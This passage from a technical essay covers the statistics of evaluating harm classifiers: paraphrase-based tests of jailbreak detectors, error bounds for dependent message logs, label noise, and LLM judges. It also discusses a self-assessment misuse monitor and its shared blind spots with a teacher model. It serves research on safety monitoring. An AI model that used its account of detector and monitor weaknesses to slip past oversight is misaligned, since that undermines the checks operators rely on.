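A rule that flags the original only when this p-value is 5% or less has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This bound holds exactly for any detector and any number of paraphrases, although with fewer than 19 the p-value can never be as low as 5%. The scores within a group can be correlated to any degree, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of the 20 prompts would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

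Punjabi tested five detectors on paraphrases of 150 harmless "anchor" prompts from XSTest and a similar benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. Even if all paraphrases of an anchor count as one observation, sampling error is at most about eight percentage points, too small to explain the differences between detectors. The rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, because both benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

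Setting a separate threshold for each prompt from its paraphrases reduced the false-positive rates to 11–23%. It also reduced the share of jailbreaks detected on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors then flagged only 10–14% of jailbreaks, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts.

This is probably because paraphrases of a harmful prompt are harmful too. A detector that responds only to meaning gives the whole group similar scores, so the original exceeds its own threshold no more often than it would by chance, and even a perfect detector would do equally badly. The fifth detector, Llama Guard 4, still caught 42%, which suggests that its scores depend more on wording. Punjabi therefore also proposes using the method to test for sensitivity to wording, and it seems much better suited to that than to deciding what to block.

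The guarantee requires exchangeability, which may not hold here. An XSTest prompt often looks dangerous because of a single word, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A paraphrase may replace that word with "stop", so the original would tend to score higher than its paraphrases. A language model's paraphrases may also be longer or more polite than a person's prompt.

The results are evidence against the assumption that the prompts are exchangeable. If they were, the p-values would be spread evenly over their possible values, whatever the detector. Punjabi found an uneven spread. The largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions was 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the detector, and every confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. Tied scores could explain some of this unevenness, but poor calibration could not, because the test uses only ranks.

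A tester can satisfy the assumption by having a language model write 20 paraphrases in the same way and choosing one at random to serve as the original. The false-positive guarantee is then exact, but it applies to that model's paraphrases, not to prompts that people write.

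## Samples linked in time or by a network

Texts that share an author or a template form groups with clear boundaries, but there is often no natural place to divide a stream of messages. One message may depend on the fifty before it, and the next message on a slightly different fifty.

Suppose a platform has a log of 100,000 consecutive messages, all correctly labelled, and a classifier that it finalised beforehand. It wants to bound the classifier's error rate on future messages from the same source. Neighbouring messages depend on each other because people reply to one another and react to the same events. This dependence affects the bound because the log is a sample from a stream rather than a fixed corpus. The methods below all assume that the source is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

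### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph has a point for each message and a link between any two messages that may depend on each other. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) uses a strict definition, in which two sets of messages must be independent whenever no link joins them. Checking messages two at a time is not enough. For example, if a third item records whether two fair coin tosses match, any two of the three items are independent, but together they determine the third.

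If six messages each depend only on the ones next to them, the graph is

1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5 – 6

We can colour the messages so that linked messages never share a colour. Two colours are enough in this example, one for the odd-numbered messages and one for the even-numbered ones. Messages 1, 3 and 5 are then independent of each other, and so are 2, 4 and 6. The smallest number of colours that works is the graph's chromatic number.

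The fractional chromatic number, written χ below, can be slightly smaller than the ordinary chromatic number because it allows overlapping sets. Each set contains only unlinked messages and has a weight, and the weights of the sets containing any given message add up to 1. The smallest possible total weight is χ. For example, five messages linked in a ring need three colours in an ordinary colouring. The ring has five unlinked pairs, and each message belongs to two of them, so every pair can have a weight of ½ and χ is 2.5.

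### Janson's inequality

In 2004 Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality to dependency graphs. For n messages that each count as 0 (correct) or 1 (error), it gives

P(p − x/n ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/χ).

The one-sided Hoeffding inequality is the same with n in place of n/χ, so n/χ is an effective sample size.

If the messages are independent, the graph has no links, χ is 1 and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's. If they form separate groups of m, with links between all the messages in a group, each group needs m colours, which the other groups can reuse. So χ is m, and the effective sample size is the number of groups. The design effect gives the same answer when ρ is 1. Janson's inequality has to allow for this extreme because the graph shows only which messages may depend on each other, not how strongly.

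Suppose that dependence in the log reaches 49 messages in each direction and then stops. Any 50 consecutive messages all have links to each other, so they need 50 different colours. Repeating the same 50 colours in order is enough for the entire log. The effective sample size is therefore 100,000/50, or 2,000, and the one-sided 95% margin is

√(ln(20)/(2 × 2,000)) = 2.7 percentage points.

For 100,000 independent messages it would be 0.39 points.

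The proof splits the log into 50 colour classes of 2,000 independent messages each. The log's error rate is the average of the error rates in these classes. The proof allows any dependence between classes, so its guarantee for the average can be no stronger than its guarantee for one class. In practice the average may be much more precise, and it is never worse in expectation. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009) prove this for classes of equal size in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*.

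The platform could therefore label only every 50th message and get the same guarantee from 2,000 labels. These messages are independent, so it could get a better guarantee by using the exact binomial bound. The table compares the upper bounds when the classifier errs on 1% of the messages in each sample.

| Method | Labels | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Janson's inequality | 100,000 | 3.7% |
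| The same colouring with a Chernoff bound | 100,000 | 1.65% |
| Exact binomial bound on every 50th message | 2,000 | 1.45% |

The Chernoff bound in the middle row accounts for the low variance of rare errors, and Hoeffding's inequality does not. About three quarters of the 2.7-point margin therefore comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, not from the dependence.

### Networks with a few dense parts

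χ can be very hard to compute for a large network. It is at most one plus the largest number of links any message has, and at least the size of the largest set of messages that are all linked to each other.

A few links can weaken the bound considerably, because the densest part of the graph determines χ. Ralaivola and colleagues give the example of a sample with a single linked pair. χ is then 2, so 100,000 messages count as 50,000, although leaving out one message of the pair would raise the effective sample size to 99,999. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, prove a different inequality for graphs without loops. With that inequality, the effective sample size is 99,997 even if both messages are kept.

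*Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Suppose one bot wrote half of the log and the other 50,000 messages are independent. Then χ is 50,000 and the effective sample size is 2. Leaving out the bot's messages raises the effective sample size to 50,000. The platform must choose which messages to leave out before it sees the errors. It must also assume that the classifier errs as often on the bot's messages as on the others. Otherwise, the estimated error rate applies only to the human traffic.

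### Mixing and the blocking argument

In real traffic, dependence probably fades with distance without disappearing completely. Every message is then linked to every other, and Janson's inequality gives no useful bound. Mixing conditions describe how fast the dependence fades. The coefficient β(a) measures how much knowing all messages so far changes the probabilities of events a or more messages later. It is the largest change over all such events, averaged over the possible pasts. A source is β-mixing if β(a) tends to zero as a grows. The related φ-mixing coefficient uses the worst past instead of the average.

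A hypothetical source has two equally common states, quiet and hostile, and switches between them with a probability of 5% after each message. If each message depends only on the current state, β(a) is at most ½ × 0.9^a.

Ralaivola and colleagues handle such sources with the blocking method that Bin Yu published in 1994. For a fixed classifier it works like this:

1. Cut the log into 2μ blocks of a consecutive messages. With a = 100, there are 1,000 blocks, so μ is 500.
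2. Take every other block, so that a gap of a messages separates each block from the next. Compare these μ blocks with imaginary ones that have the same internal structure but are independent of each other. The probability of any event differs between the two by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
3. Apply Janson's inequality to the imaginary blocks. Each is a group of a linked messages, so the effective sample size is μ.
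4. Do the same for the blocks left out in step 2. If the log's error rate is too low by more than ε, the rate in at least one half must be too, so the two failure probabilities add up.

The resulting margin is

ε = √(ln(1/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ/2 − (μ − 1)β(a).

| Block length a | Blocks in each half, μ | Margin for the two-state source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 500 | 6.3 points |
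| 250 | 200 | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 100 | 13.6 points |

Longer blocks leave less dependence across the gaps, but fewer blocks fit in the sample. With blocks of 50, the leftover dependence uses up the entire failure probability. A guarantee at that length would require β(50) to be below 0.000025, but for this source it may be as high as 0.0026.

### Why the log cannot supply its own mixing coefficients

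Nobody knows β(a) for a real log. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) points out that many results in machine learning assume that the data are mixing and that the coefficients are known. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) introduced the first estimator based on a single sequence in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*. Because β(a) involves the entire past and future, the estimator considers only a limited stretch of data. Even if the analyst records only whether the classifier was right or wrong, 50 messages have 2^50 possible patterns, about a million billion, and the log contains only 2,000 separate stretches of that length.

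Later estimators work for a much wider range of sources, but their guarantees hold only in the limit, so they provide no error margin for a log of 100,000 messages. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives estimates of β(a) that converge to the true values as the sequence grows. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) solves the corresponding open problem for the sum of the φ-mixing coefficients.

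Error margins require stronger assumptions. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) proves an expected error of order ln(n)/√n for a class of Markov processes with finitely many states. For 100,000 messages this is about 0.04, up to a constant factor, which is far too imprecise to show that β(50) is below 0.000025.

An analyst cannot use a log to detect dependence that lasts longer than the log itself. If the two-state source changed state only once per 100,000 messages on average, the log would have a 37% chance of containing no change. In that case, the analyst would see steady, apparently independent traffic and learn nothing about the error rate in the other state. The platform therefore has to justify its assumed β(a) with outside knowledge, such as how long conversations and campaigns usually last.

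### Bounds for trained classifiers

Bounds computed from the training data also get worse when messages are linked. The fractional Rademacher complexity is a weighted sum of ordinary Rademacher complexities, one for each set of independent messages. For linear classifiers, Zhang and Amini's bound on it is √χ times the bound for independent data, and the confidence term grows by the same factor, which is about 7 in the log. For a five-class linear classifier trained on 100,000 independent messages, the complexity term was about 5 percentage points at best. Applying the same proof to each colour class of the log raises it to about 36 points.

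Stability bounds depend on the learning algorithm rather than on the set of possible classifiers. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes its loss on any text by at most a small amount. The proof by Zhang, Wang and colleagues separates a message from the rest of the log by removing it and everything linked to it, up to 99 messages in all. It also merges messages into blocks until the graph has no loops. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and removing one example changes them by at most 1/n, the bound is 1.9 points above the training loss for independent messages and 27 points above it for the log.

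PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter when the training error is low. Ralaivola and colleagues' version again replaces n with n/χ. Suppose the training error is 1% and the relative entropy, which measures how far training moved the distribution over classifiers, is 100. The bound on the true error is then 1.6% for independent messages and 8.4% for the log.

### Online-to-PAC bounds since 2024

In 2023 Gábor Lugosi and Gergely Neu derived generalisation bounds from a game. In each round, a player chooses a distribution over classifiers before seeing the next message. A limit on how much worse the player can do than the trained classifier gives a bound on that classifier's true error. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) adapts the game to mixing data by showing the player each message only after a delay of d rounds, when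 its influence on new messages has mostly faded.

A delay of d reduces the effective sample size from n to about n/d. If dependence fades exponentially, d has to grow only as fast as ln n. If dependence fades like 1/d, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for independent samples.

The new condition concerns only the classifier's expected error, whereas β(a) covers every possible event. Let φ_d be the most by which a message's expected error can fall below the average, given everything at least d steps away. For a fixed classifier, the paper on networks gives the margin

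φ_d + √(χ_d ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where χ_d is the fractional chromatic number after adding links between all messages fewer than d steps apart. In a log, χ_d is simply d, and the platform can use whichever d gives the smallest margin.

Suppose the classifier errs on 0.5% of messages when the two-state source is quiet and 1.5% when it is hostile. The expected error is then within 0.5 points of the average, whatever happened nearby. Setting d = 1 therefore gives a margin of 0.5 + 0.39, or about 0.9 points, compared with 6.3 from blocking. If the two error rates were 0% and 20%, the best d would be about 40 and the margin 2.7 points. The platform still needs to know these limits in advance. The condition that Abélès and colleagues use has to hold after every possible past, while β(a) is an average over pasts. Their condition is therefore closer to φ-mixing than to ordinary β-mixing, which they describe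 as sufficient.

For trained classifiers, the newer bounds can be looser than the older ones. With a relative entropy of 100 and dependence that stops after 49 messages, the online-to-PAC bound adds 42 points to the training error, while the older PAC-Bayes bound adds about 7.

Effective sample size also falls faster in networks than in logs as d increases. If every message has ten links, up to 100 others lie within two steps of it and up to 910 within three. The guaranteed effective sample size for 100,000 messages is then about 990 at d = 3 and 110 at d = 4.

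### Many classes and dependence together

The number of classes does not matter when estimating a fixed classifier's overall error rate, whether the sample is linked or independent. The precision of a miss rate estimate for a single category depends on where that category's messages fall in the log. If 100 self-harm messages were scattered at random, only about nine would have another self-harm message within 49 places, so dependence would hardly matter. If all 100 were consecutive messages in one long conversation, their effective sample size would be 2.

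For a trained classifier, the two penalties multiply, so the complexity term grows with both the number of classes and √χ. The closest recent result is in *Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables* (Shao and Wu, 2025), which considers several learning tasks at once, each with its own dependency graph. Its bound shrinks like (ln n)/n instead of 1/√n. The paper applies the bound to Macro-AUC, which averages over labels how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. The compared pairs are dependent because the same text appears in many of them.

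The comparisons in Zhang and Amini's multi-class example are similarly dependent, because each text appears in k − 1 of them, one for each wrong class. χ is therefore k − 1, and the effective sample size is the number of texts. Both applications start from independent texts, so they do not solve the problem of training a many-class classifier on a linked stream.

### Looser bounds or stronger assumptions

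A margin of 2.7 points is too wide to be much use for a classifier that misclassifies 1% of messages. It is that wide because it allows for the worst case, in which the classifier gets each run of 50 messages either entirely right or entirely wrong.

Dependence is often much weaker than that. Suppose the correlation between errors is about 0.1 for neighbouring messages and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 50. The variance grows by a factor of

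1 + 2 × (sum of the correlations) = 5.9,

so the effective sample size is about 17,000. With an error rate of 1%, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.13 points, about a twentieth of Janson's. But the analyst has to estimate the correlations from the errors in the log. Cutting the log into long blocks and using Miller's clustered standard error avoids this step, but it requires many blocks that are nearly independent. Both methods are unreliable when errors are few.

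Spacing out the labelled messages makes much of this correction unnecessary. For the two-state source, taking every 125th message gives a sample of 800, and the remaining dependence adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability. If the classifier makes no errors on the sample, its error rate is below 0.38% at 95% confidence. A platform that is unsure how far the dependence extends can use wider gaps. Taking every 500th message gives a sample of 200 and, if there are no errors, a bound of 1.5%.

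A uniform random sample gives a valid bound on the error rate in the log itself, however the messages depend on one another. For future traffic, it is less efficient than a spaced sample because some of the chosen messages will be close together by chance. If the platform draws 2,000 messages at random and dependence reaches 49 places, these close pairs increase the variance by about 10% with the mild correlations above and nearly double it in the worst case. A spaced sample avoids close pairs, but a fixed interval can coincide with a regular cycle in the traffic, such as an automated post after every 50 messages.

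Neither kind of sample contains information about periods outside the log. If one fraud campaign lasted the entire log, the platform would learn more by spreading the same 2,000 labels over several months.

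## Error rates measured against wrong labels

The methods for linked samples assume the labels are correct. In practice, a person or a model labels each text as harmful or not, and some of those labels are wrong. The measured error rate then reflects both the classifier's mistakes and the labeller's, and a larger sample doesn't separate them.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced self-assessment, in which Claude acts as the misuse classifier for its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. It appends a short instruction after each response, and Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because the model has already processed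 the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which serves as the reference. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the reference flags 600 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 468 of the 600, so its published recall is 78% regardless of how many of the other 400 it catches. Its true recall could be anywhere from 47%, if it catches none of those 400, to 87%, if it catches all of them. In the latter case, the test would count the 400 correct flags as false positives.

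Errors that the two classifiers share make self-assessment look better than it is, and Claude's training gives a reason to expect them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, 2026), Anthropic had a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, apply the safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to imitate. The site also reports that a second stage of training rewarded Claude for, among other things, priority scores close to the teacher's. Claude is therefore likely to share any blind spot the teacher has. If the reference also runs on the teacher model, the 78% partly measures how well Claude copied the teacher, and it leaves out any harm that both miss.

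The same caution applies to the effect of model size. Across four models, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Larger models are probably better at recognising harm, but they may also resemble the reference more closely, and either would increase their agreement with it.

Other results are more reassuring. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on those harms hardly fell. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, including more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by one customer. These discoveries are evidence that self-assessment doesn't share every blind spot of the older classifiers, but they don't provide an estimate of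 how much it misses.

### How often human annotators disagree

People who label safety data also disagree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators each chose one of four actions (allow, warn, review or refuse) for 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5%. If every case has one correct answer, at least one annotator was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least half of 14.5%, or 7.2%. The disagreement rate doesn't set a similar upper limit, because both annotators can make the same mistake. All the disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed.

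How often annotators agree depends heavily on the texts. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 88% of responses on average, ranging from 64% for one type of jailbreak to 100% for two other datasets. For *BabelSafe* (2026), researchers wrote responses to be close to the boundary of a safety policy, and individual annotators matched the model-generated labels only 72.6% of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that models also disagree, with any two model annotators giving conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, and argues that people are likely to disagree more.

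Raw agreement can be high simply because most texts are harmless, so many studies report kappa instead:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators in *CourtGuard* were unanimous on 92% of one set of jailbreaks, DAN, and 80% of another, GCG, but kappa was lower for DAN, at 0.53 against 0.73. Nearly all the DAN responses must have fallen into one class, which makes agreement by chance very likely and so lowers kappa.

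*IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o's safety labels and human annotators' labels. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of guard models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The three guards flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses on average, so guards with similar flag rates can flag different responses.

Overall agreement between two classifiers is a poor guide to their agreement on harmful texts. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a DeepSeek-based judge on 400 responses. They agreed on 90% of them, calling 36 unsafe and 325 safe. But the DeepSeek judge passed 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard called unsafe, a miss rate of 42% against Llama Guard's labels. Llama Guard passed 13 of the 49 that the DeepSeek judge called unsafe, a miss rate of 27% against the judge's labels. Wei and colleagues criticised the EU's reporting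 rule for not specifying the ground truth, and the choice of reference could change a reported miss rate by this much.

### How random label errors distort a test

Take a classifier that only flags or passes texts and has a true error rate e. Suppose that a share η of the labels are wrong, at random and independently of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier seems to err when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

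apparent error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

When the classifier and the labeller are both wrong, they agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. If the classifier's error rate e is 0.5% and the labeller's error rate η is 3%, the apparent error rate is 0.485% + 2.985%, or about 3.5%. About six sevenths of the apparent errors are the labeller's. Even a perfect classifier would have only about one chance in 9,000 of completing a 299-example test without an apparent error.

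Wrong labels can distort a miss rate far more. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 100 of 100,000 texts are harmful. Suppose the labellers recognise all 100 but also mark 1% of the benign texts as harmful. This adds 999 benign texts, so 1,099 texts carry a harmful label. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 harmful texts, so its measured miss rate is 91%.

In the worked example, the classifier missed 30 of 100 harmful messages. If 1% of the 9,900 benign messages had been mislabelled as harmful, 199 messages would have carried a harmful label. The classifier would have passed about 97 of the 99 mislabelled messages, raising its apparent miss rate from 30% to 64%. A team might respond by lowering the threshold, which would block more benign messages even though most of the apparent misses were labelling errors.

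Mistakes in the other direction matter less if they are random. If labellers overlook a random fifth of the harmful texts, the rest are still a random sample and the measured miss rate is about right. But labellers often overlook the subtle texts, which the classifier also tends to miss, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. If the labellers and the classifier overlooked the same 30 messages in the worked example, the measured miss rate would be zero.

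### A bound that needs no assumptions about the noise

If a classifier assigns the wrong category to a text, either its answer differs from the recorded label or the recorded label is wrong. Therefore

true error ≤ apparent error + label error.

This upper limit holds for any number of categories, no matter how strongly the classifier's mistakes correlate with the labeller's. In the example with 3% label noise, the true error is at most 6.5%, though this limit is loose.

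To use the bound, a tester also needs an upper bound on the label error. The tester can get one by having experts recheck a random sample of the labels, as *Telling FIBS* did. If each part is allowed a 2.5% chance of failure, 368 test examples with no apparent error and 368 rechecked labels with no mistake certify a true error below 2%. For a single classifier, it is simpler to test directly on the 368 rechecked examples, which gives a bound of 1%. Bounding the label error separately saves work when many classifiers use the same labelled dataset, because the experts have to check it only once.

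The bound does not carry over to individual categories, because the label mistakes may be concentrated in one of them. In the worked example, ten of the 10,000 messages are labelled self-harm, and the classifier flagged six of them and passed four. If six of the 10,000 labels are wrong, the bound on the overall error rises by only 0.06 percentage points. But the miss rate for self-harm would be 100% if the six flagged messages were really benign, and zero if the four it passed were. Estimating the miss rate for a category that makes up a share π of all texts requires a label error rate well below π, which for rare harms is far below the rate at which people disagree about labels.

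### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the noise rates are known, it is possible to subtract their effect. Let t be the chance that the labels reveal a real error by the classifier, and f the chance that they indicate an error where there is none. Then

apparent error = e × t + (1 − e) × f, which gives e = (apparent error − f)/(t − f).

The first equation has the same form as the one for an unlabelled flag rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If labels are wrong at random with probability η, t is 1 − η and f is η. With 3% noise, an apparent error of 3.47% corrects to (3.47% − 3%)/0.94, or 0.5%.

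A small mistake in the assumed noise rate has a large effect on the corrected error. If the tester assumed 2.5% noise, the corrected error would be 1.0%, twice the true value. At 3.5%, it would be negative. Dividing by t − f also magnifies the sampling error, especially when the labels are poor. If t is 60% and f is 20%, the correction makes the standard error 2.5 times as large.

With k categories, the noise rates form a matrix M, in which M_ij is the probability that a text of true category i receives label j. If q_j is the share of texts with label j and p_i the true share of category i, then

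q_j = Σ_i p_i M_ij, or q = Mᵀp, which gives p = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ q.

The same calculation works for a confusion matrix, one column at a time, because each column is a list of counts by category. Suppose the labellers in the worked example marked 10% of harmful messages as benign and 1% of benign messages as harmful. The expected counts are then:

| Recorded label | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 65 | 124 |
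| Benign | 203 | 9,608 |

The apparent miss rate is 124 in 189, or 66%. For two classes, inverting the matrix gives

true number of harmful messages = ((1 − b)H − bB)/(1 − a − b),

where H and B are the recorded harmful and benign counts in the column, a is 10% and b is 1%. The second column gives (0.99 × 124 − 0.01 × 9,608)/0.89, or 30, and the first gives 70. The correction recovers the true miss rate of 30%, provided that the tester knows b very precisely.

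| Assumed share of benign messages marked harmful | Estimated harmful messages passed | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 52 | 42% |
| 1.0% | 30 | 30% |
| 1.2% | 8 | 10% |

At 1.3%, the estimated number of missed messages is negative. To measure b to within 0.2 percentage points, experts would have to recheck about 9,500 benign messages, nearly the whole sample. After that much work, the tester could use the experts' labels directly.

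With 13 classes, M contains 156 noise rates, and estimating those of a rare category takes many verified examples of that category. The inverse of M is least stable when labellers often confuse two categories. If they swap hate and harassment 40% of the time in each direction, a true difference between the two counts shrinks to a fifth in the recorded labels, so the correction multiplies the recorded difference by five. If 104 messages are labelled hate and 96 harassment, the corrected counts are 120 and 80, but the recorded difference of eight could easily be chance. Merging the two categories removes the instability but hides how the classifier does on each of them.

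The correction also assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true category. Borderline texts break this assumption because they confuse both people and classifiers. Suppose the classifier errs on 0.5% of texts, all of them among the 3% that the labellers got wrong in the same way. The apparent error is then 2.5%, and the corrected error is −0.5%. An error rate can't be negative, so this result at least reveals the problem. With a milder overlap, the corrected error would be positive and plausible but still too low.

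### Combining 500 human labels with 50,000 machine labels

Platforms can use a language model, often called a judge in this role, to label far more texts than people can, as Pinterest does for its prevalence estimates. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the classifier's error rate from the judge's labels and corrects the estimate with a small human-labelled sample.

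For each text, let Y be 1 if the classifier was wrong according to the human label and 0 otherwise, and let J be the same according to the judge's label. There are n texts with both labels and N with only the judge's. The estimate is

average of J over the N texts + average of (Y − J) over the n texts.

The first average is on target for the judge's version of the error rate. The second is on target for the difference between the human and the judge's versions. Their sum is therefore unbiased for the human version, however bad the judge is. The two samples are independent, so the variances add up:

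variance = Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n.

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. The judge helps if Y − J varies less than Y, and Y − J varies little when the judge seldom disagrees with the human labels.

Suppose that people label 500 texts and the judge labels those and 50,000 more. On the 500 texts, the classifier makes 17 errors according to the human labels and 19 according to the judge, with 13 in common. The two sets of labels therefore differ on 4 + 6 = 10 texts, or 2%. On the 50,000 other texts, the judge finds 1,950 errors, or 3.9%. The estimate is

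3.9% + (3.4% − 3.8%) = 3.5%.

Its standard error is √(0.0375/50,000 + 0.0200/500), or 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the human labels alone. Without the machine labels, people would have to label about 800 texts to match that precision. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human-labelled texts, so another million machine labels would hardly help.

A refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

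average of Y over the n texts + λ × (average of J over the N texts − average of J over the n texts).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If ρ is here the correlation between Y and J, the best weight makes the sample worth

n / (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.51 and the best λ is 0.67, which raises the value of the 500 labels from about 800 to about 1,000.

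The weight matters more for a better classifier. If the classifier erred on only 0.5% of texts and the judge still disagreed with the human labels on 2%, the unweighted estimate from 500 human labels and 50,000 machine labels would be about as precise as an estimate from 125 human labels alone. With a well-chosen weight, adding the machine labels doesn't reduce precision in large samples, but it doesn't improve it much either.

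Both versions require the human-labelled texts to be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and both treat the human labels as correct. Their intervals usually rely on the normal approximation, so they can be too narrow when events are rare. If the two sets of labels agree on all 500 texts, the estimated variance of the correction is zero. The exact upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 0.6%, and all of those disagreements could be errors that the judge misses. Machine labels therefore don't reduce the number of human labels needed to certify an error rate close to zero, unless the tester assumes something about the judge.

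They also save little on rare categories, because a random sample of 500 texts may contain no self-harm messages to check the judge against. For these categories, the judge's scores are more useful for choosing which texts people should read, as in stratified sampling.

### A judge no better than the classifier

Florian Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no method that corrects the judge with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

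For a classifier that only flags or passes texts, the limit follows from the formula above. The human and machine versions of the error differ exactly where the judge's label is wrong. Let e be the classifier's error rate, and suppose that the judge is also wrong on a share e of texts. The most useful judge of this kind detects all the classifier's errors and reports just as many false ones. Half of its reports are then wrong, and

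ρ² = (1 − 2e)/(2(1 − e)),

which is always below one half. The n human labels are therefore worth fewer than 2n, even with unlimited machine labels. A judge that overlooks some real errors, or is wrong more often, has a lower correlation. In the worked case the judge was wrong on 2% of texts and the classifier on 3.4%, so the limit did not apply, and the 500 labels were worth slightly more than twice their number.

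The limit is most serious for a company testing its strongest model, because the company has no better model to judge it. A small, fast misuse classifier is easier to check because a slower, more capable model can judge it. But that model must be more accurate than the classifier on the classifier's traffic, and showing this takes human labels, even if the model is known to be more capable in general.

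### Constraining the judge's error rates

Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would save far more human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sample would then be worth n + Nρ² human labels, which is about 25,900 in the example instead of 1,000. This doesn't contradict Dorner's limit, because the 500 human labels cannot provide exact knowledge of the judge's error rates.

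Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, is meant to get part of this benefit. It has three unknowns: the classifier's error rate e, the judge's chance t of detecting a real error and its chance f of reporting a false one. For a text with both labels, the four possible outcomes have probabilities et, e(1 − t), (1 − e)f and (1 − e)(1 − f). For a text with only the judge's label, the probability of a reported error is f + (t − f)e. The estimates are the values of e, t and f that make all the observed counts most probable, with t and f kept within limits.

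The method uses the human-labelled sample and a uniform prior to set the limits for each rate, which are the ends of a 75% credible interval. In the example, the judge detected 13 of 17 real errors and reported 6 false ones among 483 texts. The method therefore restricts the judge's detection rate to between 62% and 85%, and its false-report rate to between 0.9% and 2.1%. More human labels would narrow these intervals.

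Without the limits, the method has the same precision in large samples as prediction-powered estimation with the best weight. The limits reduce the variance but can introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them. When errors are rare, the false-report rate matters most. In the example, fixing f half a percentage point too high would make the estimated error rate about 0.6 points too low. The same mistake in t would have about a twenty-eighth of the effect. Bias from a wrongly fixed rate does not shrink as the samples grow, so an unconstrained method eventually does better if the numbers of human and machine labels increase together.

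Shen and colleagues tested the method on a case close to harm classification, estimating how often a small language model misclassifies toxic comments when a larger one serves as the judge. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest alternatives. A stratified version, which groups the texts by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates for each group separately, reduced it by up to about 23%. In a second test, which estimated the share of a chatbot's responses that were unsafe, the stratified version reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few human labels.

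A 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. These gains are useful for a team that wants an estimate, but one that needs a certificate should be more careful, because the method accepts some bias and a low average error does not guarantee an upper bound. The theory covers only fixed values of t and f, whereas in practice the method takes its intervals from the same labels it uses for estimation. The method also handles only two outcomes per text. The researchers suggest replacing t and f with a full confusion matrix for the judge, which would bring back the problem of estimating many noise rates from few examples.

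### Labels that are probably approximately correct

Another use of a judge is to build a labelled dataset with a guaranteed limit on its label error. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, show how to decide which machine labels to keep and which texts to send to experts. The judge must give each label an uncertainty score. The method then has four steps:

1. Experts label a random sample of the texts.
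2. For each uncertainty level u, the sample gives an upper bound on the share of all texts that have an uncertainty of at most u and a wrong machine label.
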